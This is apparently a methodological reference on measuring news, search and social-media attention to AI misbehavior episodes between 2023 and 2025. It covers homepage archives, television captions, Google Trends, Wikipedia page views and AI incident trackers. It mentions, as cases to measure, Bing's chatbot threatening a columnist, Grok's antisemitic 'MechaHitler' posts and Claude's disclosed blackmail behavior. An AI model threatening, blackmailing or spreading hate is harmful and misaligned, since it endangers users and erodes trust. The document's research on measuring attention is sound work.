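Editors signal importance on a homepage much as they do in print. Welsh and colleagues list three signals: position (higher and further left is better), size, and the use of pictures and bold type. They trained software to predict, from the text of two neighboring items, which one the *New York Times* had given more space. Its precision and recall were about 93 percent, which suggests the layout follows fairly consistent judgments. However, larger items often carry longer summaries, so the software may have inferred size from the length of the text. Similar models also did much worse for some other outlets, including Breitbart.

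Their snapshots come from homepages.news, an open-source archive that Ben Welsh manages. It launched on 22 March 2022, eleven months before the Bing episode, and has saved about 2.7 million full-page screenshots and 3.1 million lists of links from 1,172 homepages, according to its *Status report*. The Internet Archive's *Files for news-homepages-extracts* shows that homepages.news was still updating its data files in April 2026.

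The archive is long enough to compare 2023 with 2025, but individual outlets may have large gaps. Welsh and colleagues report 363,340 snapshots of 3,489 homepages, an average of about 104 each. A site captured twice a day for three years would have nearly 2,200. There may also be a gap in October 2024, because the project stores its files at the Internet Archive. The Internet Archive suffered a cyberattack on 9 October, and its Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages, was read-only when it first came back, according to Mediagazer's summary of a report in The Verge. None of the six episodes listed at the start of this reference falls in that month. Researchers should choose outlets with nearly complete records in every coverage window.

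Since March 2018, GDELT's Global Frontpage Graph has scanned about 50,000 homepages every hour and recorded each link, up to 100 characters of its text, and its position among the links on the page. It also gives that position as a percentage, which is better for comparing sites because link number 100 is at the bottom of a page with 100 links but in the top tenth of a page with 1,000. The hourly data can show when a story reached a homepage, how far it moved down and when it disappeared.

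The scans produce more than 10 million links an hour, or about 200 per homepage, including menus and footers. Appearing on a homepage is therefore only a weak sign of importance. The graph does not record the size of a headline or picture, and the order of links in a page's code does not always match what a reader sees. Some sites link to each story twice, from its picture and its headline, which would inflate a count of links. The list of sites also includes government newsrooms and satirical outlets, so the fixed panel from the previous section is needed here too.

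GDELT Project's *Global Frontpage Graph (GFG) Reaches 297 Billion Records* (2021) reports that the graph had reached that size by August 2021, but this doesn't show that it ran without a break from 2023 to 2025. A complete year should contain 8,760 hourly files (8,784 in 2024), so whole missing hours are easy to find. The June 2025 outage affected another GDELT database, so this one is worth checking too.

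Many publishers adjust their homepages to a reader's location or reading history, but an automated snapshot captures only one version. If a publisher introduced personalization between 2023 and 2025, a story might be missing from the archived page but still appear at the top for readers who follow technology.

### The Media Bias Detector

Haider and colleagues built the Media Bias Detector to track which stories major outlets promote and how they present them. It began collecting data on 1 January 2024 with ten outlets: five newspapers (the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *USA Today*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Britain's *Guardian*), the broadcasters Fox News and CNN, the websites HuffPost and Breitbart, and the Associated Press news agency.

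The system captures each homepage every four hours from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. Eastern Time. It ranks the articles by their distance from the top of the page, headline size, and the presence and size of pictures. It then downloads the text of the top 30 but, to save money, labels only the top 20. OpenAI's GPT-4o gives each article one topic and one subtopic, scores its tone and political lean from −5 to +5, and classifies it as news, analysis or opinion. When three people labeled 512 articles by topic, the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

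In the published data, prominence mainly determines which articles are included, and any article that reached the top 20 qualifies. A count of unique articles therefore gives a story that led a homepage all day the same weight as one that was briefly in twentieth place. It also gives more weight to outlets that replace their stories quickly. Counting the snapshots in which a story appeared, along with its rank in each, would measure prominence better.

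The system also groups each day's articles into events. It links articles with very similar text, keeps groups of at least three, and uses GPT-4o to add missing articles and remove unrelated ones. In a test on 1 October 2024, the day of the vice-presidential debate, it placed 361 of 791 articles in 22 events. The largest, about Israel and Iran, had 75 articles, while a Verizon outage had three. The groups had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.92. However, the minimum of three articles could exaggerate a decline in minor episodes, because an episode with three articles in a day would count as an event, while a later one with two might not.

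Topic labels are a poor way to find AI episodes because each article gets only one. An article about Grok's antisemitic posts could fit under technology, business or politics. Searching headlines and text for names, as in the previous section, avoids this problem.

The detector's main weakness for testing the claim that attention has waned is its starting date. Its data begin almost eleven months after the Bing episode. Coverage of Gemini's pictures in February 2024 can be compared with coverage of Grok's posts in July 2025, but there are no figures for 2023. If attention dropped sharply during 2023 and then leveled off, the data would show only the period after the drop.

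The team added eleven outlets in May 2025, including the BBC, Reuters and Bloomberg, so totals for all outlets would jump in the same month that Anthropic disclosed Claude's blackmail. A comparison over time should therefore use only the original ten. The count also depends on how a unique article is defined. Haider and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports more than 150,000 unique articles for 2024, while the published version, which describes merging duplicate web addresses, reports more than 140,000.

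Haider and colleagues plan to extend the data to the years before 2024 with screenshots from the Internet Archive. According to the Internet Archive's *On World Press Freedom Day, a Call to Keep the News Preserved*, the *New York Times* and *USA Today*, both among the original ten outlets, have since started blocking the Wayback Machine. Blocking new copies doesn't necessarily remove old ones, but researchers should confirm that the copies from February 2023 are still accessible. They could also apply the detector's ranking method to the screenshots at homepages.news.

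Comparing homepages across years requires snapshots taken at the same frequency. A story that spends two daytime hours near the top of a homepage has a 50 percent chance of appearing in snapshots taken four hours apart, but only about a 17 percent chance if they are twelve hours apart. Using two snapshots a day for 2023 and five for 2025 would catch up to three times as many of these brief appearances in the later year, which could hide a real decline. The simplest remedy is to keep only two snapshots a day, from the same times in both years.

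### Television airtime

Researchers can estimate how often broadcasters mentioned an episode by searching television captions. The GDELT Project's *The New Television Explorer Launches!* describes a tool that searches captions from 163 stations, which the Internet Archive has recorded for all or part of the period since 2009. The tool divides each broadcast into 15-second clips and reports the percentage of a station's clips that contain the search term. A station recorded around the clock has 5,760 clips a day, so 1 percent would mean about 58 clips contained the term.

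Counting matching clips only approximates airtime, because one mention makes a whole clip count. Ten matching clips could come from two and a half minutes of continuous discussion or from ten passing remarks. A long report that names Grok only at the beginning might match just once. To avoid irrelevant matches, a researcher can require a second term, such as "Microsoft" for Bing, in the same clip or the one before or after it.

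The October 2024 cyberattack on the Internet Archive interrupted the caption series for 2023 to 2025. Around spring 2025, the GDELT Project announced in *Television News Visual Explorer* that it had begun processing the later recordings, but its public search tools were still offline. The Bing and Gemini episodes fall before the break, and the Claude and Grok episodes fall after it.

The GDELT Project has also made machine transcripts of 5.15 million broadcasts that had no captions. These fill many gaps, but a search could now return matches from broadcasts that the old tool couldn't search. Machines and human captioners may also make different mistakes with unfamiliar names such as "Grok". Researchers comparing two years should search the same kind of transcript for both, use stations with good records in both years, and divide the number of matches by the number of clips recorded each day.

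The Vanderbilt Television News Archive offers a smaller but more consistent record. It holds the regular evening newscasts of ABC, CBS and NBC since 1968, CNN since 1994 and Fox News since 2004, with a summary of each story. William Adams used its index for *Whose Lives Count?* (1986), which measured how much time ABC, CBS and NBC gave to each of 35 natural disasters in the month after it happened. The same method would suit AI episodes, using the total length of the stories broadcast within thirty days of each episode instead of the number of matching clips. But a few evening newscasts have little room for technology, and many episodes would probably get no airtime.

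### A simple prominence score

A prominence score combines the number of articles with their placement. One simple version gives three points for a front-page article, two for the front of a section and one for an inside page. Articles that ran only online need a separate score based on homepages. Here are two invented episodes in the same panel of newspapers:

| | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
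| Front-page articles | 2 | 10 |
| Section-front articles | 4 | 8 |
| Inside articles | 34 | 6 |
| Total articles | 40 | 24 |
| Prominence score | 48 | 52 |

Episode A received two-thirds more articles than Episode B but has a lower score. If B happened in 2023 and A in 2025, attention would appear to rise when measured by article count and fall slightly when measured by score.

The weights are arbitrary, and nobody has shown that a front-page article is worth exactly three inside ones. Other choices give different results:

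| Weights (front, section front, inside) | Episode A | Episode B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 40 | 24 | A |
| 2, 1.5, 1 | 44 | 38 | A |
| 3, 1, 1 | 44 | 44 | Tie |
| 3, 2, 1 | 48 | 52 | B |
| 5, 2, 1 | 52 | 72 | B |

If an inside article is worth one point, B scores higher whenever twice the front-page weight plus the section-front weight exceeds seven. The 3-2-1 scale gives eight, so a small change in the weights could erase B's lead.

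Before choosing weights, researchers can check whether they affect which episode ranks higher by comparing the two episodes on three counts: front-page articles, front-page and section-front articles together, and all articles. If one episode leads on all three, it will score higher under any positive weights that decrease from the front page to the inside pages. Here B leads by 10 to 2 on the first count and 18 to 6 on the second, but A leads by 40 to 24 on the third, so the ranking depends on the weights. Publishing the three counts is then more informative than publishing a single score.

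A large panel can supply enough inside articles for a comparison, but front-page articles are scarce. The *New York Times* ran ten about Hillary Clinton's emails in eight days before the 2016 election, as Haider and colleagues note, whereas an AI episode may get one or none. Suppose four of twelve episodes reached a newspaper's front page in 2023 and two of twelve did in 2025. The rate would have halved, but if chance alone decided which six of the 24 episodes made the front page, four or more would come from 2023 about 32 percent of the time. Adding newspapers helps less than it would if their editors chose stories independently, because editors respond to the same events and watch one another.

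Competition from other big stories affects front pages more than it affects article counts. On the day a war begins, an AI episode may drop off every front page even if reporters write about it as much as they otherwise would have. Researchers should therefore record the lead story on each front page and homepage during the coverage window.

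## Search interest, page views and social-media volume

To learn whether the public lost interest in AI misbehavior, researchers have to look at what people searched for, read and posted, because article counts and front pages record what editors did. Google Trends, Wikipedia page views and social-media archives offer some evidence, but the tools and their users changed considerably between 2023 and 2025.

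### How Google Trends makes its numbers

Google Trends is a free website that shows how popular a search term has been over time. According to Google's help pages, the company takes a sample of searches, divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100, where 100 is the highest point in each request. The scores therefore show relative popularity, not the number of searches. Google ignores repeated searches by the same person within a short time and shows a zero for any term that too few people searched for.

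Because the score is based on a term's share of all Google searches, it can fall while searches for the term rise. If searches for Grok grew by 10 percent and all Google searches grew by 20 percent, Grok's score would drop by about 8 percent.

The scaling causes more trouble. Moon and Barlev (2026), in *Google search data for psychological scientists*, warn that Google rounds scores to whole numbers, so one enormous peak can hide the differences between all the other points. Here is an invented example for a chatbot's name:

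| | Searches per million | Score with launch week included | Score with launch week left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch week | 1,000 | 100 | – |
| First episode | 24 | 2 | 100 |
| Second episode | 16 | 2 | 67 |
| Ordinary week | 4 | under 1 | 17 |

The second episode drew a third less search interest than the first, but both score 2 on Google Trends when the request includes launch week. Adding a much more popular term, such as "ChatGPT", to the same request has a similar effect. West (2020) notes in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* that a less popular search can even return only zeros.

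Google Trends gives daily scores for requests of up to 270 days and weekly scores for requests of up to five years. Bing's threats and Grok's antisemitic posts are 29 months apart, so comparing them day by day takes two requests. Each request is scaled separately, so a score of 100 shows only that interest in that chatbot was highest on that day within the requested period.

Including the same reference term in both requests can make their peaks comparable. Suppose "crossword" averages 40 in the request where Bing peaks at 100, and 50 in the one where Grok peaks at 100. Bing peaked at 2.5 times the level of "crossword", and Grok at twice that level. If "crossword" was equally popular in both months, Grok's peak was 20 percent lower than Bing's. But if a request for weekly data on "crossword" alone shows that its popularity grew by 25 percent between the two months, the peaks were equal.

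Moon and Barlev describe a study of 100 animal species that used this method, with "Lion" included in every request. West automated the method with a set of reference searches that range from very popular to obscure and are all calibrated against one another. The software finds a reference close enough in popularity to the term being studied to keep rounding errors small.

In July 2025 Google (2025) announced a programming interface that keeps scores on the same scale across requests, which makes the reference term unnecessary. The scores still aren't counts. The interface covers only the last 1,800 days, so the launch of the new Bing will drop out of its range in January 2028. Researchers must apply for access. According to Google's application page, the ordinary website now compares up to eight terms at once instead of five. One request for weekly data from 2023 to 2025 could therefore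 include a term for each of the six episodes listed at the start of this reference, as long as no term is so popular that it pushes the other scores close to zero.

### Samples that vary and series that break

Google draws a new sample of searches every day, so the same request can return different scores on different days. On six different days, Moon and Barlev downloaded data on American searches for the words "I'm sad" and for the broader subject of sadness. On a scale where 1 means the downloads were identical, agreement averaged 0.95 for series without zeros, 0.73 for those with up to 10 percent zeros, and 0.06 for those with more than half zeros. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, found a correlation as low as 0.496 between two samples, even for a fairly popular economic topic.

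Many searches about AI are too rare to measure well. *SignalAudit-QD* (Rafe, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) collected monthly American scores for 20 AI-related searches and found that eight had zeros in at least half the months before 2020. Zeros are a problem only if they appear within the coverage window, so the zeros for the months before anyone used a word such as "MechaHitler" do no harm.

Researchers can reduce the noise in Google Trends data by repeating a request on several days and averaging the results. Repeating it within a day usually doesn't help, because Google stores the answer for 24 hours. *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* (2020) avoids this problem by changing the dates slightly. For example, one can sample 5 January twice by requesting 4 to 5 January and then 5 to 6 January. Google also adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, which can create false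 spikes in rare searches.

The Trends website marks changes in Google's methods in 2011, 2016 and 2022, all before the Bing episode. Google may have made another change without announcing it. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) describes repeated downloads of data on the same 161 flu-related searches for 52 American locations. Zeros made up 64 percent of the scores downloaded on 11 February 2024 and 84 percent of those downloaded two weeks later, and the share stayed high. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people between those two downloads.

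However, those are the dates of the downloads, and each download covered many years of searches. Google therefore seems to have changed how it reported the whole history, including searches made long before February 2024. A researcher who saved Bing's scores in 2023 should not compare them with Grok's scores from 2025. If the researcher downloads both again today, Google will probably use the same method for both.

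Two companies have reported stranger movements in Google Trends. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* describes identical spikes across unrelated searches one October, probably in 2025. Assertive Media's *Could query fan outs impact Google Trends demand data* shows searches for "seo" (search engine optimization) rising almost vertically in 2025 and 2026 after two decades of gradual change. Assertive Media suspects that Trends is counting searches by AI systems, although Google's help pages state that Trends leaves out the internal searches of its own AI products. Neither company has confirmation from Google, and both sell services built on search data. Their reports still justify downloading data for a few unrelated terms, such as "umbrella" and "lasagna", for the same dates as a precaution. If those terms jump in the same week as "Grok", the cause is probably Google Trends itself.

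Google's separate Trending Now page lists searches that are currently surging, but Google keeps each list for only seven days. The archive described in *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026) has saved these lists since 2024, so it does not cover the earlier Bing episode. The paper cautions that Google gives search volumes in broad ranges and may change how it detects trends at any time.

### Searching for the product or the episode

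Trends accepts two kinds of query. A *search term* matches the words people typed, so "grok hitler" finds every search that contains both words in any order. A *topic* is Google's grouping of searches about one subject, meant to include misspellings and other languages. Google does not publish how it sorts searches into topics. Moon and Barlev mention a suggestion that the sorting depends on which links people click, and they found that topics are often inadequate in languages other than English.

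A Google Trends topic can separate searches for Gemini the chatbot from searches for the zodiac sign, but it can't separate people who want to read about the chatbot's images of racially diverse Nazis from people who want help with their homework. "Grok" has the same problem, and many people type "Bing" into Google simply to reach Bing. As these products gained users, searches for their names would have risen even if nobody cared how they behaved.

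A query that names the misbehavior, such as "MechaHitler" or "gemini nazi", avoids most of this. But it misses everyone who heard the news and typed only "grok", and it may be rare enough to produce zeros. It also works best when the episode gave people a memorable word. Grok's episode gave them "MechaHitler", but someone curious about Bing's threats could have typed "sydney", "bing chat", "creepy chatbot" or the name of the columnist the chatbot told to leave his wife. Searches for the specific term therefore give a minimum for interest in the episode, and searches for the product's name, minus ordinary interest, give something closer to a maximum.

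### Subtracting a baseline

To remove ordinary interest, researchers estimate how many searches the product would have attracted anyway and subtract them:

excess interest = total score in the coverage window − (average daily score beforehand × days in the window)

The average might come from the four weeks before the episode. In this invented example, both products are on the same scale and the window is thirty days:

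| | Bing | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily score beforehand | 10 | 30 |
| Expected total over thirty days | 300 | 900 |
| Actual total | 660 | 1,140 |
| Excess interest | 360 | 240 |

Grok's total search interest is 73 percent higher than Bing's, but its excess over the baseline is a third lower. Expressing the excess as a percentage of the baseline would exaggerate the decline, because Bing's interest rose by 120 percent and Grok's by only 27 percent, and that gap partly reflects Grok's larger everyday audience. Subtracting the baseline is fairer for estimating how many additional searches each episode caused.

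If the product is growing, the result depends heavily on the baseline. If Grok's ordinary level rose from 30 before the episode to 36 afterward, a reasonable estimate for the days in between is 33. Using that estimate makes the expected total 990 and reduces the excess from 240 to 150. Researchers should therefore report the result for more than one baseline.

The effect of product launches is harder to remove, and every episode except Replit's happened close to a big launch. Microsoft announced the new Bing days before the chatbot's threats made news. Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini two weeks before it suspended the pictures, so most earlier searches for "Gemini" were not about the chatbot. AI Overviews reached the American public about ten days before the glue advice spread. Anthropic disclosed Claude's blackmail on the day it released the model, and xAI released Grok 4 the day after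 the "MechaHitler" posts.

One way to separate the effect of Grok 4's launch from that of the antisemitism scandal is to look at an earlier Grok launch. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and a researcher could assume that Grok 4 would have caused a similar rise without the scandal. That assumption is a guess, but it is better than attributing the whole July surge to either one.

### Wikipedia page views

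The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes daily page views for each article. The figures go back to July 2015 and are not sampled or rescaled. They tend to agree with Google Trends. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media* (2026) used both sources to measure demand for information before and after a vaccination campaign began, and found that their patterns were consistent before the campaign.

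Few AI episodes have their own Wikipedia article in the first days, so most readers go to the article about the product. Researchers need to subtract that article's baseline views here too. They also have to add up the views of old and new titles, because Wikimedia stores counts by title and editors rename articles when companies rename products, as when Microsoft changed Bing Chat's name to Copilot.

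The larger difficulty is telling readers from bots. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* attributes 35 percent of page views to bots, and Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion bot views in 2025. Wikimedia labels the bots it recognizes so data users can exclude them, but its filter failed badly in spring 2025.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025), the engineers' log of the problem, reports that page views classified as human from Brazil reached 1.5 billion in May, up from 275 million a year earlier. Human views across all countries appeared to rise by 9 percent. The old filter classified any visitor with fewer than ten page views as human before applying its other tests, so it missed programs that made short, rapid bursts of requests under many identities.

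The engineers noticed that these programs kept opening "diff" pages, which compare two versions of an article and are seldom visited by ordinary readers. They wrote a rule that uses this pattern to identify the internet addresses involved. In an early test, the rule removed about 85 percent of the supposedly human traffic they examined from 25 May, the peak of the surge, and 3 to 4 percent from an ordinary day in April. They then worked to reduce the number of real readers misidentified as programs, put the rule into use that summer, and began correcting the data for the previous couple of months.

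The Claude, Grok and Replit episodes all fall in or near the corrected period, while the counts for the three earlier episodes still come from the old filter. If the new rule removes an extra 3 percent or so of ordinary traffic, the 2025 episodes will look slightly smaller than they should, but an episode that multiplies an article's views several times will still stand out. Anyone who downloaded figures for May to July 2025 before the correction should download them again.

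Bots can also distort the count for a single article. Pageviews Analysis, a popular tool for looking up page views, recommends comparing desktop and mobile views when a spike has no obvious cause. Pew excluded pages with less than 5 percent or more than 95 percent of their views from mobile devices. Some bots will pass any such test. The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, published an analysis arguing that human readership is lower than the charts suggest.

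Researchers may want to divide an article's views by the total human views of the same Wikipedia language edition, to allow for changes in overall readership. The Wikimedia Foundation's broadest count of monthly views rose from an average of 18.1 billion in the year to June 2023 to 19.4 billion in the following year, but it includes suspected bots, so it can't show whether more people were reading.

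### Questions that moved to chatbots

After the correction, Wikimedia found that human page views in the preceding months of 2025 were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. It blamed generative AI and social media, which give people answers without their visiting Wikipedia. This change would reduce views of an article about Grok even if just as many people were curious about Grok.

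Google's AI Overviews, which arrived between the Bing and Grok episodes, have probably contributed. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found an overview on about 14 percent of them. Overviews appeared on 65 percent of searches phrased as questions and less than 10 percent of the rest. Someone who types "what did Grok say about Hitler" may read the overview and stop there, in which case Google Trends still counts the search but Wikipedia gets no page view.

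A question put to ChatGPT instead of Google is missing from both records. Google Trends partly corrects for this because it divides by all searches, so scores would stay the same if every kind of search moved to chatbots at the same rate. But people who follow AI news probably use chatbots more than most. If they moved 20 percent of their searches to chatbots while searches in general fell by 5 percent, scores for AI episodes would drop by about 16 percent even if interest had not changed.

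Comparing AI episodes with other technology stories that appeal to a similar audience, such as large data breaches, would help explain the drop in searches. If searches about data breaches fell just as much between 2023 and 2025, the change in habits is the more likely explanation.

### Access to social-media data

Social-media posts are closer to public discussion than searches are, and before 2023 they were easy to count. Twitter's academic program gave approved researchers free access to up to 10 million posts a month from its full archive. On 2 February 2023, five days before Microsoft announced the new Bing, Twitter said it would end free access to its data. It introduced paid plans at the end of March and closed the academic program over the next few months. The cheapest new plan that allowed searching cost $100 a month for 10,000 posts, which a single large episode could use up in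 hours. Access on the academic program's scale reportedly cost tens of thousands of dollars a month.

Researchers who collected posts about Bing while the old program was running could not collect posts about Grok on the same terms. Paying for archive access today would cover both years, but the archive leaves out deleted posts and posts from closed accounts. Posts from 2023 have had two more years to disappear, so a count made now would undercount posts about Bing and could hide a decline between the two episodes.

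Reddit began restricting its data in the same spring. In May 2023 it cut off Pushshift, the archive that most academic studies of Reddit relied on, and in July it started charging heavy users of its data. Volunteers have continued to publish monthly collections of posts and comments, which makes Reddit easier to follow through all three years than X (called Twitter until July 2023). Reddit grew quickly, from 73 million daily users at the end of 2023 to about 110 million in mid-2025, so the number of posts about an episode should be divided by the total number of posts. A fixed list of communities would serve the same purpose as the fixed panel of outlets.

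Researchers and journalists used CrowdTangle to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram and the reactions to them. Meta, which owned the tool, closed it on 14 August 2024, after the Bing, Gemini and AI Overviews episodes but before the other three. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, includes older posts and can therefore cover the whole period, but only approved researchers from universities and nonprofit organizations can use it, and most newsrooms lost access. It also covers a different set of accounts, so figures saved from CrowdTangle in 2023 don't match it.

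### Users who moved and accounts that aren't people

While access was shrinking, many users changed platforms. Meta opened Threads, a rival to Twitter, in July 2023. Bluesky, another rival, let anyone join from February 2024 and passed 30 million users in early 2025. If one episode drew 100,000 posts on Twitter in 2023, and a similar one in 2025 drew 70,000 on X, 20,000 on Threads and 10,000 on Bluesky, a count from X alone would show a 30 percent drop even though the total had not changed.

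Dividing by all posts on X would not fully correct for users leaving the platform, because those who left were not a random sample. Journalists and academics were prominent among them, and both groups tend to post about misbehaving chatbots. Adding up posts across platforms is better, but a post on Bluesky may reach a very different number of readers than a post on X.

Automated accounts inflate counts on every platform, and cheap language models have made them harder to recognize. Botometer, a widely used program for estimating whether a Twitter account was automated, stopped receiving new data when Twitter ended free access. Counting unique accounts instead of posts limits the influence of any one bot, and removing identical posts filters out the crudest campaigns, but neither method detects a large group of accounts that each post something slightly different.

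Reactions to Grok's misbehavior are hard to count on X because Grok also misbehaved there. By the time of the "MechaHitler" posts, users could tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer. A search for "Grok" in X posts from July 2025 therefore returns unrelated requests, such as checking a football statistic, along with Grok's replies, the antisemitic posts, attempts to provoke more of them, and discussion of what had happened. Only the discussion clearly represents attention to the episode. Bing's conversations, by contrast, were private, and the public saw only the screenshots that users chose to share.

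It is easy to exclude Grok's own account, but excluding every post that tags it would also remove some people's complaints about the chatbot. Someone would have to read a random sample to estimate the share of posts about the episode, as with newspaper articles. The record would still be incomplete, because xAI deleted many of the offending posts, and replies to them may no longer be recognizable as being about the episode. xAI had also bought X that March, so the same company ran the chatbot, removed the posts and controlled access to the data.

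### Which series can show a trend

A comparison between 2023 and 2025 needs one method that covers both years and an audience that stayed roughly the same. The available series differ widely on both counts:

| Series | Same method for 2023 and 2025? | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Google Trends, all years downloaded together | Yes, as far as anyone outside Google can tell | Large changes over time |
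| Google Trends, files saved in different years | No | One episode |
| Wikipedia page views | Nearly, with a stricter bot filter from 2025 | Large changes over time |
| Reddit, fixed list of communities | Yes, if the volunteers' archives are complete | Changes within those communities |
| Facebook and Instagram, through the Content Library | Yes, for approved researchers | Changes among the accounts it covers |
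| X | Only with paid access, and with many users gone | One episode |
| Threads and Bluesky | No, since neither was open to the public in February 2023 | One episode |

Google Trends and Wikipedia page views are the best measures of overall public attention, but neither can detect a small decline. The stricter bot filter, Wikipedia's loss of readers and the move to chatbots could together lower the later figures by 10 or 20 percent, and the choice of baseline could matter even more. These distortions would be unlikely to explain a drop of half or more in excess interest in comparable episodes if it appeared in both series, under several baselines, and without a similar drop in interest in other technology stories.

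Data from X remain useful for following a single episode hour by hour. They can show whether users were already sharing Grok's posts before the first news article appeared, and how soon the discussion died down after xAI intervened.

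## Counting reports in AI incident trackers

AI incident trackers group news reports by event, but neither of the two main trackers holds every article about an event. People build the AI Incident Database (AIID) by hand from submitted reports, while software builds the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) from a news feed. The makers of both want to help people learn from the harm AI does. A researcher could use either tracker to estimate attention by dividing the number of reports by the number of incidents for each year and checking whether the average is falling.

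### How the AI Incident Database makes an entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID by filling in an online form with the article's web address, title, authors, publication date and full text. An editor searches the database for the same event and, if it is already there, attaches the report to its entry. Otherwise the editor decides whether the event qualifies and, if it does, writes a new entry with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the system, its developer, its user and the people harmed.

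The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five conditions for an incident: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, some harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. Errors that stay inside testing and wrong answers that nobody relied on usually fail these conditions, but editors can file them as "issues", a separate type of record for hazards. Under the October 2026 rules, Claude's blackmail and Google's advice to put glue on pizza would probably both be issues unless someone documented harm. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as a growing set of rules, so editors may have judged an episode in 2023 by different standards from one in 2025.

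Editors add a second outlet's article, a lawsuit or an official investigation to the incident's existing entry. A separate event normally gets its own entry, but editors can file it as a "variant" if the system, causes and harms closely match those of a known incident. A coordinated campaign can have one entry for the whole operation and others for particular events within it, so the same report may appear in more than one entry. Unless researchers remove these duplicates before calculating an average, they will count some articles twice.

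The rules for adding reports are the biggest problem for measuring attention. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to add a report when it contributes important facts, a primary document, a formal response or a substantially different perspective. They discourage syndicated copies and rewrites. An episode with 1,000 articles might therefore have 20 reports in the database, and a later one with 300 articles might have 15. Coverage would have fallen by 70 percent, but the number of reports would have fallen by only 25 percent.

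The compilers collected the first entries differently. According to the AI Incident Database's account of its history, they searched Google for each event, opened promising links in the first three pages of results, and added those with good information about the event. This method probably gave famous early events more reports than they would have received from an editor looking only for new facts. These entries predate the Bing episode, but they could make a series that starts earlier appear to decline.

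### How the OECD's monitor makes an entry

AIM starts with Event Registry, the news database described earlier, which groups articles about the same happening into "events" and tags them with concepts. Every day AIM retrieves the events tagged with AI-related concepts, such as machine learning or facial recognition. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens next:

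1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, checks a summary of each event and removes those that seem irrelevant.
2. A larger model, GPT-4o, labels each remaining event as an incident (AI led to harm), a hazard (AI could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, using their text. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the whole event becomes a hazard.
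4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, using articles from three highly ranked outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD's summary table for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) gives around 10 incidents or hazards a day from about 1,000 AI events, but a note below the table gives an average of 30. Either rate makes AIM far larger than the AIID. AIM listed about 18,579 incidents and hazards in October 2026, whereas the AIID's numbering had reached 1,618 at the end of July.

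AIM sometimes fails to merge reports about the same story. On 21 and 22 October 2026, it had separate entries about critical flaws that AI systems had found in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. It labeled one an incident and the other a hazard. Like the separate entries for Bing, this split lowers the average number of reports per incident.

A third tracker is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), whose name suggests a wider scope than AI alone. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes it as indexing similar public reports by a different method. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, combined all three trackers and cautions that they rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting.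 If all three show the same trend, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share many gaps in coverage.

### Incidents per year and reports per incident

Journalists usually cite trackers for their annual incident counts. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), an article in *Time*, reported that the AIID's count rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. By October 2025, that year's total had passed the total for 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI.

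These figures don't refute the claim that attention is waning, because an incident counts once whether one newspaper reported it or five hundred did. The claim is about the reaction to each incident, so the relevant figure is the number of reports per incident.

The AIID's average of 4.4 reports per incident dates from October 2025. An earlier count is available from Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, who downloaded the whole database on 1 August 2024. Subtracting one count from the other shows what the AIID added in between:

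| | Incidents | Reports | Reports per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | 721 | 3,545 | 4.9 |
| 13 October 2025 | 1,200 | 5,300 | 4.4 |
| Added in between | 479 | 1,755 | 3.7 |

The added incidents averaged 25 percent fewer reports than the older ones, and the true gap may be larger, since some of the 1,755 reports probably belong to older incidents. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that attention declined, because the older incidents had had years to accumulate reports, while some of the new ones were only weeks old.

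The mix of incidents changed too. Figures in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* work out to 7.5 reports per incident for driverless cars (565 reports on 75 incidents) and 3.8 for deepfakes (1,114 reports on 296 incidents). If a database went from equal numbers of the two to four deepfake incidents for every car incident, its average would fall from 5.6 to 4.5 reports per incident, or 20 percent, even if coverage of each kind stayed the same. A similar shift has happened at the AIID. Before 2023, driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often involved, according to Booth, but incidents with deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined.

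The average number of reports per incident isn't comparable across trackers either. Ledford also searched AIM for incidents affecting American workers from January 2023 to August 2024 and found 600, with 6,744 news reports, or 11.2 per incident. That is more than twice the AIID's average at the time. The most likely reason is that AIM's software keeps many near-identical articles that the AIID's editors would leave out, though incidents affecting workers may also differ from other incidents.

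Even within one tracker, an average can conceal what happened to the most heavily covered cases. The AIID's totals would be the same if its incidents were distributed like this (the breakdown is invented):

| | Incidents | Reports on each | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 180 | 10 | 1,800 |
| Major | 20 | 75 | 1,500 |
| All | 1,200 | 4.4 on average | 5,300 |

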